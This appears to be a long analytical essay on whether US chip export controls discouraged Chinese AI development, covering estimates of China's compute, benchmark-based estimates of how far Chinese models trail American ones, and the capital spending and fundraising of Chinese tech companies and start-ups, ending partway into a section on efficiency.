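Some Chinese data centres have reportedly lacked customers, although a country short of compute should have few idle chips. ChinAI's *China's Compute Year in Review*, a translation of an article from the Chinese technology site Leiphone, describes 2025 as a year of frenzy and growing pains for the industry. *"Experts" wrong again* (kdwalmsley, 2026) says that MIT Technology Review had questioned where the demand for China's new data centres would come from, and replies that start-ups across Asia now rent the spare capacity. It notes that a signal takes only 32.7 milliseconds to travel from Shantou, in southern China, to Singapore and back. That delay is short enough to make such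 rentals practical, but it does not show how full the data centres are.

Another estimate of Chinese compute depends heavily on how many chips are assumed to be idle. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have? A Demand-Side Analysis* starts from the work that Chinese AI systems do. Running models for users would keep about 237,000 H100-equivalents busy around the clock. Because chips sit idle between requests, the analysis assumes they are busy 55 percent of the time, which raises the number needed to 431,000. Training adds 128,000, for a total of about 558,000. The analysis then assumes that only 20 percent of the chips China has bought are working at any moment, because others are in transit, newly installed or in reserve. That assumption implies that China has bought 2.8 million H100-equivalents.

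This result matches ChinaTalk's count of chips, but the 20 percent comes from conversations and common estimates. At 10 percent the estimate would be 5.6 million, and at 30 percent it would be 1.9 million. The calculation also seems to count some idle time twice, because the 558,000 already includes chips waiting for work. Dividing only the busy chips by 0.2 would give about 1.4 million. The method is weak evidence for the 2.8 million, and it cannot show that four-fifths of China's chips are idle.

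Some chips can sit idle while others are scarce. ChinaTalk suggests that China may have plenty of compute for running models but too few of the powerful chips it needs for training. Supply was tight by November 2026. Kok and colleagues report that SMIC was operating at 98 percent of capacity and that buyers such as DeepSeek faced waits of more than a year for the latest chips. The shortage seems to be limiting developers more than discouraging them, since those who had lost interest in AI would not be waiting for chips.

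### Who makes the estimates

IFP, McGuire and Feith all favour tighter controls. A low estimate of Huawei's output helps their case because it is evidence that the controls work, while high estimates of smuggling and offshore compute support closing loopholes. Nvidia wants to sell to China, so it has a reason to emphasise Huawei's strength. McGuire reports that worries about Huawei as a rival contributed to the Trump administration's decision to allow H200 sales.

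Chinese and American estimates of China's chip production differ. In June 2025 the US Commerce Department said that China would make 200,000 AI chips that year, while people familiar with Huawei's plans expected 300,000 to 400,000. Huawei admits that its individual chips are weaker and aims to make up for this by using more of them, for example by linking 384 in its CloudMatrix system. But the production gap is large whichever estimate is right, because even doubling IFP's higher figure for Huawei would leave the American companies making over 20 times as much compute.

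A reader of ChinaTalk's count cited a speech on a Chinese government website that put China's total AI compute at 1,590,000 petaflops at the end of 2025. A petaflop is a thousand trillion calculations per second. If the figure refers to 16-bit calculations, it equals about 1.6 million H100s, slightly below the American estimates for chips inside China. If it refers to 8-bit calculations, it equals about half as many.

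Estimates of market share also appear to conflict. Hutong says that Nvidia had 55 percent of China's AI chip market in 2025, while Epoch AI finds that Huawei overtook it as the main source of new compute. Both could be true if Hutong counts sales or chips, because one Huawei 910C provides as much compute as five Nvidia H20s.

### How Chinese compute can grow while the gap widens

Under Bloomberg's forecast, Huawei's output would rise 68 percent, from 95,000 B300-equivalents in 2025 to 160,000 in 2026. IFP expects American output to rise from 3.67 million to 6.89 million over the same period. The absolute gap would nearly double, from about 3.6 million to 6.7 million, and the ratio of American to Huawei output would rise from 39 to 43. If Huawei instead tripled its output, the ratio would fall to 24, but the absolute gap would still grow to 6.6 million.

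Usable compute is growing quickly too. Before the November 2026 rule on offshore compute, IFP projected that the Chinese total would rise from 4.6 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026 to 8.8 million a year later. Over 40 percent of the increase would come from offshore compute, which would grow from about 1 million to 2.8 million. If the rule held offshore compute at 1 million and nothing else changed, the total would still reach 7 million, a rise of about 50 percent.

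The controls could have discouraged Chinese AI development despite this growth, because the AI boom can hide their effect. If the boom quadrupled the prize for both sides while the controls doubled the laggard's unit cost, the laggard's input in the lottery would rise from 25 to 44, instead of to 100 without the controls.

The ratio is more informative because the boom cancels out of it. If both sides in the lottery value the prize equally, the ratio of their inputs depends only on their unit costs. IFP estimates that a dollar spent on the B30A, a weaker version of the B300 that Nvidia proposed for China, would buy 2.9 times as much performance as a dollar on the 910C. If Chinese developers had to rely on chips like the 910C, the model would predict that American developers have about three times as much compute, whereas the estimated ratio is five.

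The difference might be due to limits on what Chinese companies could buy, lower spending, or smaller potential returns. There may also be nothing to explain, since the American advantage is only about threefold at the top of ChinaTalk's range, 4.8 million H100-equivalents.

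## How far behind are Chinese models?

Chinese models have trailed American ones since the controls began, usually by about four to nine months. In July 2026 a Chinese model, Kimi K3, came within weeks of the leaders on one popular index, but newer American models have since widened the gap. Estimates of the gap vary mainly because they use different tests. Chinese models tend to do best on published tests and worst on tests whose questions developers have not seen.

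### How to count a gap in months

Evaluators compare models with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. To estimate how many months a Chinese model is behind, they look up when an American model first scored at least as high. For example, Epoch AI, which combines many benchmarks into one Capabilities Index, gives a score of 145.1 to Kimi K2 Thinking, which the Beijing start-up Moonshot AI released on 6 November 2025. The first American model to score that high was OpenAI's o3, which scored 146.8 and was released on 16 April 2025. K2 Thinking was therefore almost seven months behind.

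scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, calls this the backward-looking gap. The forward-looking gap is the time the laggard will need to reach the leader's present level, which is a forecast. Because two models rarely have exactly the same score, one can count from the American model just above the Chinese one, which gives a low estimate, or from the one just below, which gives a high estimate. A third method compares trend lines fitted to each country's best models. Between Chinese releases the gap grows by a day every day, so estimates made just after a Chinese launch tend to be low.

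Epoch AI finds that every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American. Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. Some Chinese experts say the gap has narrowed sharply. In China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), Zhang Yaqin of Tsinghua University says China was two to three years behind before DeepSeek's breakthrough and has been two to three months behind since.

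### The US government's tests

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, tests Chinese models itself. It found that K2 Thinking was the most capable Chinese model when it came out, but did not estimate how many months it trailed US models. K2 Thinking nearly matched OpenAI's GPT-5 on a test of general knowledge, scoring 89.3 percent to GPT-5's 89.8, and slightly beat it on one mathematics test. On Cybench, a set of hacking problems, K2 Thinking scored 40 percent and GPT-5 scored 73.5.

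DeepSeek V4 Pro followed in April 2026. CAISI (2026) tested it on nine benchmarks in five domains: cyber, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. The table compares some of its scores with those of two American models, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released two months before V4 Pro, and OpenAI's newer GPT-5.5.

| Benchmark | Published? | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
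|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | Yes | 90% | 91% | 96% |
| FrontierScience | Yes | 74% | 72% | 79% |
| PUMaC 2024 (mathematics) | Yes | 96% | 95% | 96% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software) | Yes | 74% | 79% | 81% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (cyber) | Yes | 32% | 46% | 71% |
| PortBench (software) | No | 44% | 60% | 78% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract reasoning) | Only to a few outsiders | 46% | 63% | 79% |

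CAISI combines the results using item response theory, a method from educational testing that treats models as students and tasks as exam questions. Each model has a capability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and the chance that the model solves the task is 1/(1 + e^−(θ − δ)). CAISI then finds the values of θ and δ that best fit all the results. On CAISI's capability scale, a 400-point increase multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten.

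V4 scored 800, Opus 4.6 scored 999 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. On a task that V4 solves half the time, Opus 4.6 should therefore succeed about 76 percent of the time and GPT-5.5 about 93 percent. GPT-5, from August 2025, was the American model closest to V4, so CAISI put the lag at about eight months.

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) covers a model that Z.ai, another Beijing company, released on 16 June. Its overall capabilities were similar to those of GPT-5.2, from December 2025, which implies a lag of about six months. Its cyber capabilities matched those of Opus 4.6, which was only four months older. On PortBench it scored 42 percent, well below Opus 4.6, although Z.ai had placed its coding ability between those of the later Opus 4.7 and 4.8.

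### Is eight months too many?

DeepSeek estimated that V4 trailed the leading models by 3 to 6 months. According to CAISI, DeepSeek's published results implied a lag of only about two months, since they put V4 level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. One objection to CAISI's own result is that it depends on including tests that V4 does badly on. CAISI replies that it committed to its benchmarks in advance, whereas DeepSeek selected the benchmarks in its own report.

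The weighting is harder to defend. CAISI gives each domain a fifth of the total but used only one benchmark each for cyber and abstract reasoning, so two tests determine two-fifths of V4's result. V4 did poorly on both. CAISI also ran only part of the cyber test on V4 and estimated the rest statistically. Another fifth comes from three mathematics tests on which all the leading models get nearly everything right.

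A model's score also depends on the test setup, such as the tools it can use and how much text it may produce. CAISI acknowledges that its SWE-Bench scores tend to be lower than other evaluators'. It gave all models the same agent software and comparable budgets, and reproduced DeepSeek's published GPQA-Diamond result to check for errors in its setup. That makes the comparison consistent, but V4 might still do better with agent software designed for it.

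CAISI is part of the department that runs the export controls, and outsiders cannot check its unpublished tests. But private testing firms have since found the same pattern, with Chinese models further behind on unpublished questions than on published ones. The gap is probably longer than two months, though it may be somewhat shorter than eight.

### Kimi K3 and the claim that China had caught up

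In June 2026 David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, put the American lead at six to nine months, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026). On 16 July Moonshot announced Kimi K3. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests models, gave K3 57 points on its Intelligence Index, against 60 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 59 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Fable 5 had come out 37 days before K3's announcement, and GPT-5.6 Sol seven days before.

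Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, responded with a report titled "China has caught up in frontier AI". He argued that K3 had overturned the conventional estimate of six to eight months and that the gap was now close to "a matter of weeks", according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* agreed, citing K3's win over both American models in a test of building web pages. But thezvi, in *On Kimi K3*, called the Axios article wrong, and the newsletter Interconnects estimated that the gap had shrunk to perhaps three to five months.

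scaling01 calculated the lag on two indices. On the Artificial Analysis index, K3 was 1.2 to 1.6 months behind, which supports Fedasiuk. On Epoch AI's index, it had a preliminary score of 155.5 and was 4.4 to 5.3 months behind. The trend lines put China's lag at 2.9 months on the first index and 6.1 on the second.

The indices disagree because they measure different things. scaling01 points out that 58 percent of the Artificial Analysis index came from short coding problems and agent tasks, in which a model uses tools over many steps. Moonshot is strong in both. Epoch AI's index accounts for each benchmark's difficulty, and K3 did worse than the seven-month-old GPT-5.2 Pro on FrontierMath, a set of very hard math problems. Moonshot's own comparison covered 35 benchmarks, none of them in cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, and K3 beat Fable 5 on only 12.

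K3 did worst on cyber tasks. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and CAISI tested it on ExploitBench, which asks a model to turn 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine into working attacks. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that K3 scored 32.2 percent and the leading American models scored 76.2 percent. The most serious kind of attack, arbitrary code execution, lets an attacker run any program on the target. K3 achieved this on none of the 41 tasks, while the American models did so on 20 on average.

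*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) also describes a simulated attack on a company network. K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models, though it completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts.

These results compare K3 with the American models that are best at hacking, and the testers had switched off some of those models' safeguards. The gap with other American models was smaller. In CAISI's earlier tests for the GLM-5.2 report, GPT-5.5 scored 41 percent on ExploitBench and Opus 4.8 scored 38. K3 may also have learned from the outputs of American models, which often refuse to help with hacking, and that could have left it weaker at hacking than at other tasks. The tests refute the claim that China had caught up in every important area, but they don't measure the overall gap well.

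UK AISI had earlier estimated that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were four to seven months behind, down from six to ten months at the start of 2025. Epoch AI finds that open-weight models have lagged closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026.

| Chinese model | Released | Basis of the estimate | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 Thinking | November 2025 | Scores from Epoch AI | almost 7 months |
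| DeepSeek V4 Pro | April 2026 | CAISI | about 8 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | April 2026 | DeepSeek | 3 to 6 months |
| GLM-5.2 | June 2026 | Closest American model in CAISI's tests | about 6 months |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | scaling01, Artificial Analysis index | 1.2 to 1.6 months |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | scaling01, Epoch AI's index | 4.4 to 5.3 months |

### Gaps of two or three percent

Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, an annual report on the field, put the top American model 2.7 percent ahead of the top Chinese one. It used scores from Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one (Rogelberg, 2026). Arena turns these votes into ratings like those in chess. If the American model has about 1,500 points, a 2.7 percent lead is about 40 points, and by the standard formula it would be expected to win 56 percent of votes against the Chinese model.

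So voters only slightly prefer the American model. But many of their questions are easy enough for both models to answer well, so the votes are weak evidence of which model can do difficult research or long programming jobs. Stating the lead as a percentage is also misleading, because the rating scale has an arbitrary zero point. Adding 1,000 points to every rating would reduce the lead to 1.6 percent without changing how often either model won.

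According to China Daily, Bloomberg Intelligence estimated that the gap fell from 15 percent early in 2026 to 9 percent in May and about 3 percent after DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash in September. Harder tests of the same model gave very different results.

### The gap since September 2026

K3 had trailed GPT-5.6 Sol by only two points, but the American companies soon released stronger models. By 3 September, Claude Fable 5.1 was five points ahead of Sol, according to Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026).

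In September, Artificial Analysis gave more weight to unpublished questions to prevent gaming. It then introduced version 5 of its index on 27 October, with 60 percent of the weight on tests with private questions or answers. Artificial Analysis (2026) reports that the gap between the best model and the best open-weight model grew from 3 points to 12. Claude Opus 5.5 led with 58, while Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 46. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 32, below Anthropic's small model Claude Haiku 5.5.

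Private questions explain only part of the increase, because the new version also has harder science tasks. On one set of these, K3.1 Pro scored 34 percent and GPT-6 Astra scored 63 percent. K3.1 Pro still ranked first on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests how well models use a computer's command line. Chinese models have caught up in some kinds of practical work, but not in the hardest scientific problems.

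American companies released another round of models in November. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65, according to Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*. That is 19 points above K3.1 Pro's October score. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) puts GPT-6.2 Astra second with 62, five points above its predecessor, and gives Google's Gemini 4 Carbon 60. Moonshot and Alibaba also released models that month, so the gap at the start of December may have been less than 19 points.

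*Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) gives scores for those November models on GDPx, a new benchmark of 206 tasks in fields such as chip design, finance and biology. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 19.3 percent and Fable 5.2 scored 16.4. The best model from any other developer, Gemini 4 Carbon, scored 10.9, so every Chinese model scored lower. The true lead of the top two is probably larger, because their safety filters block some of the tasks.

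Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives GPT-6 Astra a score of 166 on Epoch AI's index, about 10.5 points above K3's preliminary score. Epoch AI calculates that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since late 2024, so the difference is roughly nine months of progress. K3.1 Pro has probably closed some of that gap, but the November models have probably widened it. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, also warns of a lag of up to nine months.

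### Models that American laboratories hold back

All these comparisons date a model from its release, but the company's employees may have been using it for months by then. Anthropic's staff had Claude Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026. The company announced it on 7 April, initially for selected organisations, and released the similarly capable Fable 5 to the public in June.

scaling01's trend line predicts that a Chinese model will match Mythos Preview on Epoch AI's index in March 2027. That would be nine months after Fable 5 came out, 11 months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, and more than 12 months after its staff could use it. Public models would therefore understate the gap by over three months.

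Release dates understate the gap only if American laboratories hold back finished models for longer than Chinese laboratories do. scaling01 thinks they do, because American laboratories test more for safety and face legal uncertainty over models that could help with cyberattacks or weapons. Such delays may have made K3 look closer to the frontier than it was. GPT-6 and Fable 5.1 were probably already finished in July, though they reached the public weeks later.

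### Why a small gap is not proof of high effort

Catching up is usually cheaper than leading, because the leader has already found out which methods work. Chinese developers can also train their models on the outputs of American ones. A Chinese model's score may therefore partly reflect American developers' work.

A country's best model also reveals little about the rest of its AI industry. ChinaTalk's *Chinese AI Will Match America's* compares compute to factory equipment. A company with fewer production lines can still make an excellent product, but it can't make as many or sell them as cheaply. Even American companies use only a fraction of their compute to train their leading models. If several Chinese start-ups gave up on large models and one well-funded laboratory continued, the capability gap might not change, even though total effort had fallen.

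Even a large fall in a lagging laboratory's effort could be hard to detect. Suppose that capability depends only on compute and that the compute used for the best models grows fivefold each year. A laboratory with a fifth of the leader's compute will always be one year behind. If it halves its compute, it will fall only about five months further behind. Estimates of the lag for Kimi K3 alone range from just over one month to six months, so measurement error could hide the whole effect.

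## Did Chinese companies invest less or more?

China's largest internet companies have invested far more in AI since the controls began, and their spending grew fastest in 2026. Tencent spent 166 billion yuan ($25 billion) on equipment and buildings in the first nine months of 2026, about seven times as much as in all of 2023. Some start-ups stopped training large models, but competition from other Chinese companies explains this at least as well as the controls do. The biggest companies would probably have spent more if they could have bought the chips they wanted.

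### Spending by the four largest companies

Capital spending is what a company pays for things it will use for years, such as data centres, land and chips. It is a useful measure of effort because listed companies publish it every quarter. It leaves out salaries and the rent that Chinese companies pay for offshore compute, so it understates what they spend on AI.

Tencent, which owns the messaging app WeChat, tripled its capital spending from $3.4 billion in 2023 to $10.7 billion in 2024, according to RTÉ's *Tencent to boost AI spending in 2025 after beating Q4 estimates*. 2024 was the first full year after the United States blocked the H800 chip. 郑 (2026), in *资本开支814亿、同比增527%*, reports that Tencent's capital spending from January to September 2026 was 179 percent higher than a year earlier and equaled 27 percent of its revenue, compared with 12 percent in 2024.

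In February 2025 Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud computing company, promised to invest more than 380 billion yuan in AI and cloud computing over three years, more than it had invested in them over the previous ten. 王 (2026), in *外卖翻篇，阿里把钱砸向AI*, calculates that Alibaba spent 244 billion, or 64 percent of the total, in the first six quarters. Some of that money had previously gone to a price war over food delivery, in which Alibaba lost about 35 billion yuan in the third quarter of 2025. A year later it had cut those losses to about 10 billion a quarter while spending 50.5 billion on capital projects.

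ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, is not listed, so its spending figures come from analysts and unnamed insiders. Ngo (2024), in *ByteDance leads China's big tech spending with $11B in 2024*, cites an estimate of 80 billion yuan for that year. Pandaily's *ByteDance Plans RMB 160 Billion in Capital Spending for 2026* (2025), citing the Financial Times, gives about 150 billion for 2025 and a plan for 160 billion in 2026. *ByteDance raises 2026 capex by at least 25% amid AI boom* (Feng, 2026) reports that the company then increased that plan by at least a quarter. Later the same month, Bloomberg's *ByteDance Weighs Capex of as Much as $70 Billion in AI Push* (2026) reported that it was considering up to $70 billion (about 467 billion yuan). Bloomberg describes this as more than double the 2025 total, but it is triple the Financial Times figure for 2025, which may be too low.

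The search company Baidu is the smallest of the four. It spent 11.4 billion yuan in the second quarter of 2026, about three times as much as a year earlier, according to NextFin News.

| Company | Earlier spending (billion yuan) | Later spending (billion yuan) | Ratio | Main changes in the controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tencent | 24 (2023) | 77 (2024) | about 3 | H800 blocked, October 2023 |
| ByteDance | 80 (2024) | 150 (2025) | 1.9 | Memory restricted, December 2024; H20 blocked, April 2025 |
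| ByteDance | 150 (2025) | 200 to 467 (2026, planned) | 1.3 to 3.1 | H200 permitted, January 2026 |
| Tencent | 60 (January to September 2025) | 166 (January to September 2026) | 2.8 | H200 permitted, January 2026 |
| Alibaba | 32 (July to September 2025) | 50 (July to September 2026) | 1.6 | H200 permitted, January 2026 |
| Baidu | 4 (April to June 2025) | 11 (April to June 2026) | about 3 | H200 permitted, January 2026 |

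Huawei, Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent did not significantly cut their combined spending on research and development after the first chip rule in October 2022. It stayed between $9 billion and $13 billion a quarter from 2021 to 2024 (DIGITIMES, 2025). This is only a rough guide to their investment in AI, because the budgets cover much more than AI and a company could have moved money into or out of it without changing the total.

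Forecasters did not expect the 2026 increase. Jon Peddie Research's *China's Internet giants commit $84B to AI infrastructure by 2027* cites a Goldman Sachs projection that the four companies would invest $84 billion by 2027, 60 percent more than in 2025. The upper end of ByteDance's plans for 2026 would nearly match that alone. Tencent expects its cash payments to stay near their peak through 2027 and then probably decline, according to Yicai Global's *Tencent's Capex to Remain at Peak Levels Through 2027*. Payments at the third quarter's rate of 65 billion yuan would total about 260 billion yuan a year.

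### Money that companies could not spend

Tencent's spending rose overall, with one dip in the third quarter of 2025. The growth rates that 郑 reports imply that it spent 13 billion yuan that quarter, down from an average of 23 billion in the previous two. The United States had stopped sales of the H20 that April. Tencent had told investors that its capital spending would be a "low teens" percentage of revenue in 2025, but over the first nine months it was less than 11 percent.

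Tencent could easily have afforded more, since its operating profit in that quarter was about 72 billion yuan. A shortage of chips could explain its low spending, but chip deliveries are uneven, so one low quarter is weak evidence. The evidence for ByteDance is more direct, as Pandaily reports that it could have spent much more in 2026 if it had been able to get more advanced chips.

Compute may also have grown more slowly than spending. Alibaba attributes part of the growth in its capital spending to more expensive chip components, according to *云业务利润倍增、千问百亿投入，阿里Q3资本开支504.77亿* (饶, 2026). Tencent's president, Martin Lau, described equipment prices in 2026 and 2027 as high and expected them to fall sharply in 2028. Memory prices rose worldwide in 2026, so the controls caused only part of the price increase.

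The totals also don't show a shift toward domestic chips. Feng reports that ByteDance spent a larger share of its increased budget on them to reduce its political risk and because Beijing had asked companies to buy them.

### How start-ups raised money

Start-ups cannot pay for chips out of profits from shopping or advertising, so they are more likely than the giants to give up. Two of them, Z.ai and Shanghai-based MiniMax, went public to raise money. Z.ai listed in Hong Kong on 8 January 2026 at a value of $7 billion and was worth $65 billion by 17 July, according to CAISI. That was about 600 times its 2025 revenue of $105 million. Z.ai also planned a second listing in Shanghai. In September it began raising another $5 billion by selling shares and convertible bonds, which investors can exchange for shares, according to 凤凰网's *因加大AI投入，字节跳动2026上半年净利润下降* (2026).

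Investors would not pay such prices if they thought the American lead had made Chinese AI worthless. But they may have valued Z.ai mainly because it was one of the few AI developers whose shares they could buy.

DeepSeek had relied on money from the hedge fund of its founder, Liang Wenfeng, but in mid-April 2026 it began to look for outside investors. ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek V4* (2026) translates reporting by the Chinese news site 36Kr, whose sources said DeepSeek needed the money to train larger models and to keep and recruit staff. It had already postponed work on image and video generation because it was short of compute and cash, and it had lost important researchers to Tencent, ByteDance and the phone maker Xiaomi.

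Two of 36Kr's sources said one large company had discussed becoming DeepSeek's only outside investor, but that Liang refused to give it a 20 percent stake. DeepSeek therefore had access to money, but not on terms Liang would accept. ChinaTalk also blames Liang for concentrating on research after DeepSeek's success in early 2025 instead of building a business that could have paid for its chips.

### The start-ups that stopped

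Contest theory predicts that the first sign of discouragement will be the weakest competitors dropping out, and at least two well-known Chinese start-ups fit that prediction. In January 2025 Kai-Fu Lee, the founder of 01.AI, said the company would stop trying to train the largest models because only big technology companies could afford to. Much of its training team moved to a joint laboratory with Alibaba. Baichuan narrowed its business to medicine in 2025 and built a medical model on top of one of Alibaba's open Qwen models, which saved it the cost of training a large model from scratch.

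Lee's reasoning is close to the discouragement effect, since he judged that further effort was unlikely to be profitable. But the rivals that made it unprofitable were largely Chinese. ByteDance and Alibaba had far more money, and in December 2024 DeepSeek released V3, a strong model that anyone could use for free. Start-ups in other countries faced the same problem without any chip controls.

The controls may still have contributed by making compute more expensive for companies without stockpiles or data centres of their own. Kok and colleagues quote Benjamin Ho, an analyst at Maybank, who considers Moonshot and MiniMax the most vulnerable to the November 2026 rule because they would have to rent compute from their competitors. If either stopped training large models in 2027, the case for blaming the controls would be stronger than it is for 01.AI.

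Other companies more than made up for the lost spending. Tencent's capital spending in the first nine months of 2026 was 107 billion yuan higher than a year earlier, an increase of more than twice Z.ai's value when it listed. Many of the people also kept working on AI. 01.AI's engineers went to Alibaba, and researchers who left DeepSeek joined other companies that train models. Chinese AI development became more concentrated in a few large companies, which may have reduced the variety of ideas tried.

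### What executives said about catching up

In a 2024 interview Liang said that money had "never been the problem" for DeepSeek and that the bans on advanced chips were. By 2026 DeepSeek was short of both money and chips. Money was short partly because leading models had become much more expensive to train, so a fund that could pay for a model in 2024 could no longer pay for its successor.

Other Chinese developers have been pessimistic about overtaking the Americans. At an event in January 2026, Justin Lin, then head of Alibaba's Qwen models, said there was a 20 percent chance or less that a Chinese company would do so within three to five years. Tang Jie, Z.ai's founder, warned at the same event that the gap might be growing. Z.ai still planned to train more models, and had raised money on the stock market to do so two days earlier.

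ByteDance is an even clearer case. In August its managers told staff that foreign rivals had widened their lead in large models, according to 财新网's *字节跳动开全员会复盘AI业务进展 称大模型被海外竞对拉开差距* (2026). *张一鸣定调坚持自研后，字节开了一场全员会* (吕, 2026) reports that the chief executive, Liang Rubo, said ByteDance would accept being behind in the short term and keep developing its own models. In November its co-founder Zhang Yiming told the AI teams that they could compete with OpenAI and Anthropic but would not catch up before 2029 or 2030, according to 第一财经's *张一鸣再发声谈字节AI* (2026).

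In the race models of Harris and Vickers, a competitor that expects to stay behind for at least three more years should slow down. Yet ByteDance was planning to spend up to $70 billion, perhaps because it can earn a great deal without overtaking OpenAI. ChinaTalk notes that the leading American laboratories have always restricted access to their models in mainland China, where ByteDance's Doubao became the most downloaded chatbot. ByteDance competes for customers in China mainly with Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek, so a large American lead does little to discourage it.

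Zhang also blamed data for ByteDance's lag. 金融界's *字节跳动据报数周内推AI智能体 计划最高投入700亿美元* (2026) reports that he thinks ByteDance trains its models on a data set several orders of magnitude smaller than those of its leading competitors, or at least a hundred times smaller. But training a model of the same size on ten times the data takes about ten times the compute, so a shortage of chips can also limit how much data a company uses.

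Tencent's Lau did blame a lack of chips, saying after the November rule that every Chinese company had less advanced compute to work with, whether it rented or built abroad. 郑 (2026), in *腾讯称资本开支2027年仍将处于峰值，已通过国内供应链增加算力*, adds that Lau thought domestic chips could fully support running Tencent's models and would eventually be good enough for training. By Lau's account, chip supply was limiting Tencent, but the company expected the shortage to ease.

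### Was money the real limit?

Some evidence suggests that Chinese companies lack money more than chips. ChinaTalk estimates that Western venture capital is six times as large as China's and goes only to American labs. Gulf investors have put about $100 million into MiniMax and Z.ai, and roughly $15 billion into Anthropic and OpenAI. Revenue is also low. Radar Digital's *China doubles AI investment to US$ 139 billion* (2026) compares $139 billion of Chinese AI investment in 2026 with only $10.7 billion in revenue from AI models. Both figures are rough, and the comparison leaves out what companies earn by renting out chips or using AI in their own products.

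Baidu fits this explanation best. Its advertising revenue fell 22 percent in the third quarter of 2026, according to 凤凰网's *千亿市值互联网巨头，股价跌回五年前* (2026). Its capital spending dropped to 7.3 billion yuan, over a third less than in the previous quarter, but it still spent 4.7 billion yuan more than it took in. Its shares had fallen about 46 percent since the start of the year, which made it expensive to raise money by selling new ones. Yet its revenue from renting out AI chips nearly tripled, so Baidu had customers for more compute.

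The three larger companies could still raise plenty of money. ByteDance increased a planned loan to $29.6 billion because banks were so willing to lend, according to TechNode's *ByteDance reportedly lines up a $29.6 billion syndicated loan* (2026). Alibaba raised HK$80 billion (about $10 billion) by selling shares in August. Tencent spent 69 billion yuan more than it took in during the third quarter, mainly because it prepaid for compute. Without those prepayments, it would have had 17 billion yuan left over.

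AI spending is nevertheless starting to reduce profits. ByteDance's net profit fell to $20 billion in the first half of 2026 although its revenue rose by about 30 percent, according to The Information's *ByteDance’s First-Half Profit Drops to $20 Billion, Weighed Down by AI Spending*. Its profit margin was 16.7 percent, down from 26 percent in 2023. If the returns disappoint, China's big tech companies may invest less for reasons that have little to do with the controls.

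A shortage of chips can also cause a shortage of money. When DeepSeek released V4 in April 2026, it said it could serve only a limited number of requests because it lacked high-end compute. Whenever it had to turn away or slow down customers, it lost revenue that could have paid for the next model. Scarce capital probably explains more of the difference between American and Chinese start-ups, while the supply of chips matters more to Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance.

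### Alibaba's warning in November 2026

On 19 November, three days after the United States announced its rule on offshore compute, Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, told investors that the company might lower its target of more than 20 gigawatts of data centres worldwide by 2032. 钛媒体's *吴泳铭：建设超过20GW规模全球数据中心的目标可能下调* reports that Wu said capital spending might also fall, but that Alibaba would invest more actively in domestic compute. Alibaba also lowered its goal for cloud revenue growth in the next financial year from 50 percent to between 30 and 45 percent.

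Kok and colleagues report that bankers also stopped work on a $480 million loan for Nvidia chips at a Malaysian data centre that would serve ByteDance. At least two of Nvidia's server partners suspended deliveries to customers in South-East Asia. Nothing indicates that ByteDance itself had stopped wanting the compute.

Alibaba's statement also suggests that the company was constrained more than discouraged. Its cloud revenue from outside customers had just grown 64 percent in a year, and it kept its goal of raising that revenue above $100 billion by 2030. According to Yicai Global's *China's Alibaba to Use More Domestic Computing Power*, Wu expected cloud growth to return to more than 50 percent in the second half of 2028. After 2027, most of the company's new AI chips would probably come from its own chip unit, T-Head. Discouragement is more plausible abroad, where Alibaba competes directly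 with American cloud companies and may decide that data centres without the best chips are not worth building.

Reports of the same call differ on when Alibaba's spending will peak. 饶 and 钛媒体 report that Wu expected the heaviest investment in 2027 and the first half of 2028, but Yicai Global reports that Alibaba was already moving past its period of heaviest investment. The later peak is more likely, because Wu did not expect the company to take in more cash than it spent until the second half of 2028, according to 饶.

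Spending in the second half of 2027 should be a better test than spending over the next few quarters, for which companies have already signed contracts and paid for chips in advance. 王 reports that T-Head's next chip, the Zhenwu V900, is due to enter mass production in the first quarter of 2027, with large clusters on sale in the second quarter. If the chips arrive on time and customers are still waiting for compute, but Alibaba cuts its spending or puts the money back into food delivery, it will have chosen to invest less in AI. If T-Head is late, Alibaba may spend less because it has too few chips to buy.

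## Did scarcity make Chinese laboratories more efficient?

Chinese laboratories have become very good at saving compute, and a shortage of chips probably made them work harder at it. But most of the techniques behind DeepSeek's models would be just as useful to an American company, and some of them began in American laboratories. The clearest effect of the controls is that DeepSeek arranged its calculations to suit the slow links between H800 chips. Efficiency has not closed the compute gap, because American companies can use the same methods on many more chips.

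### What induced innovation predicts

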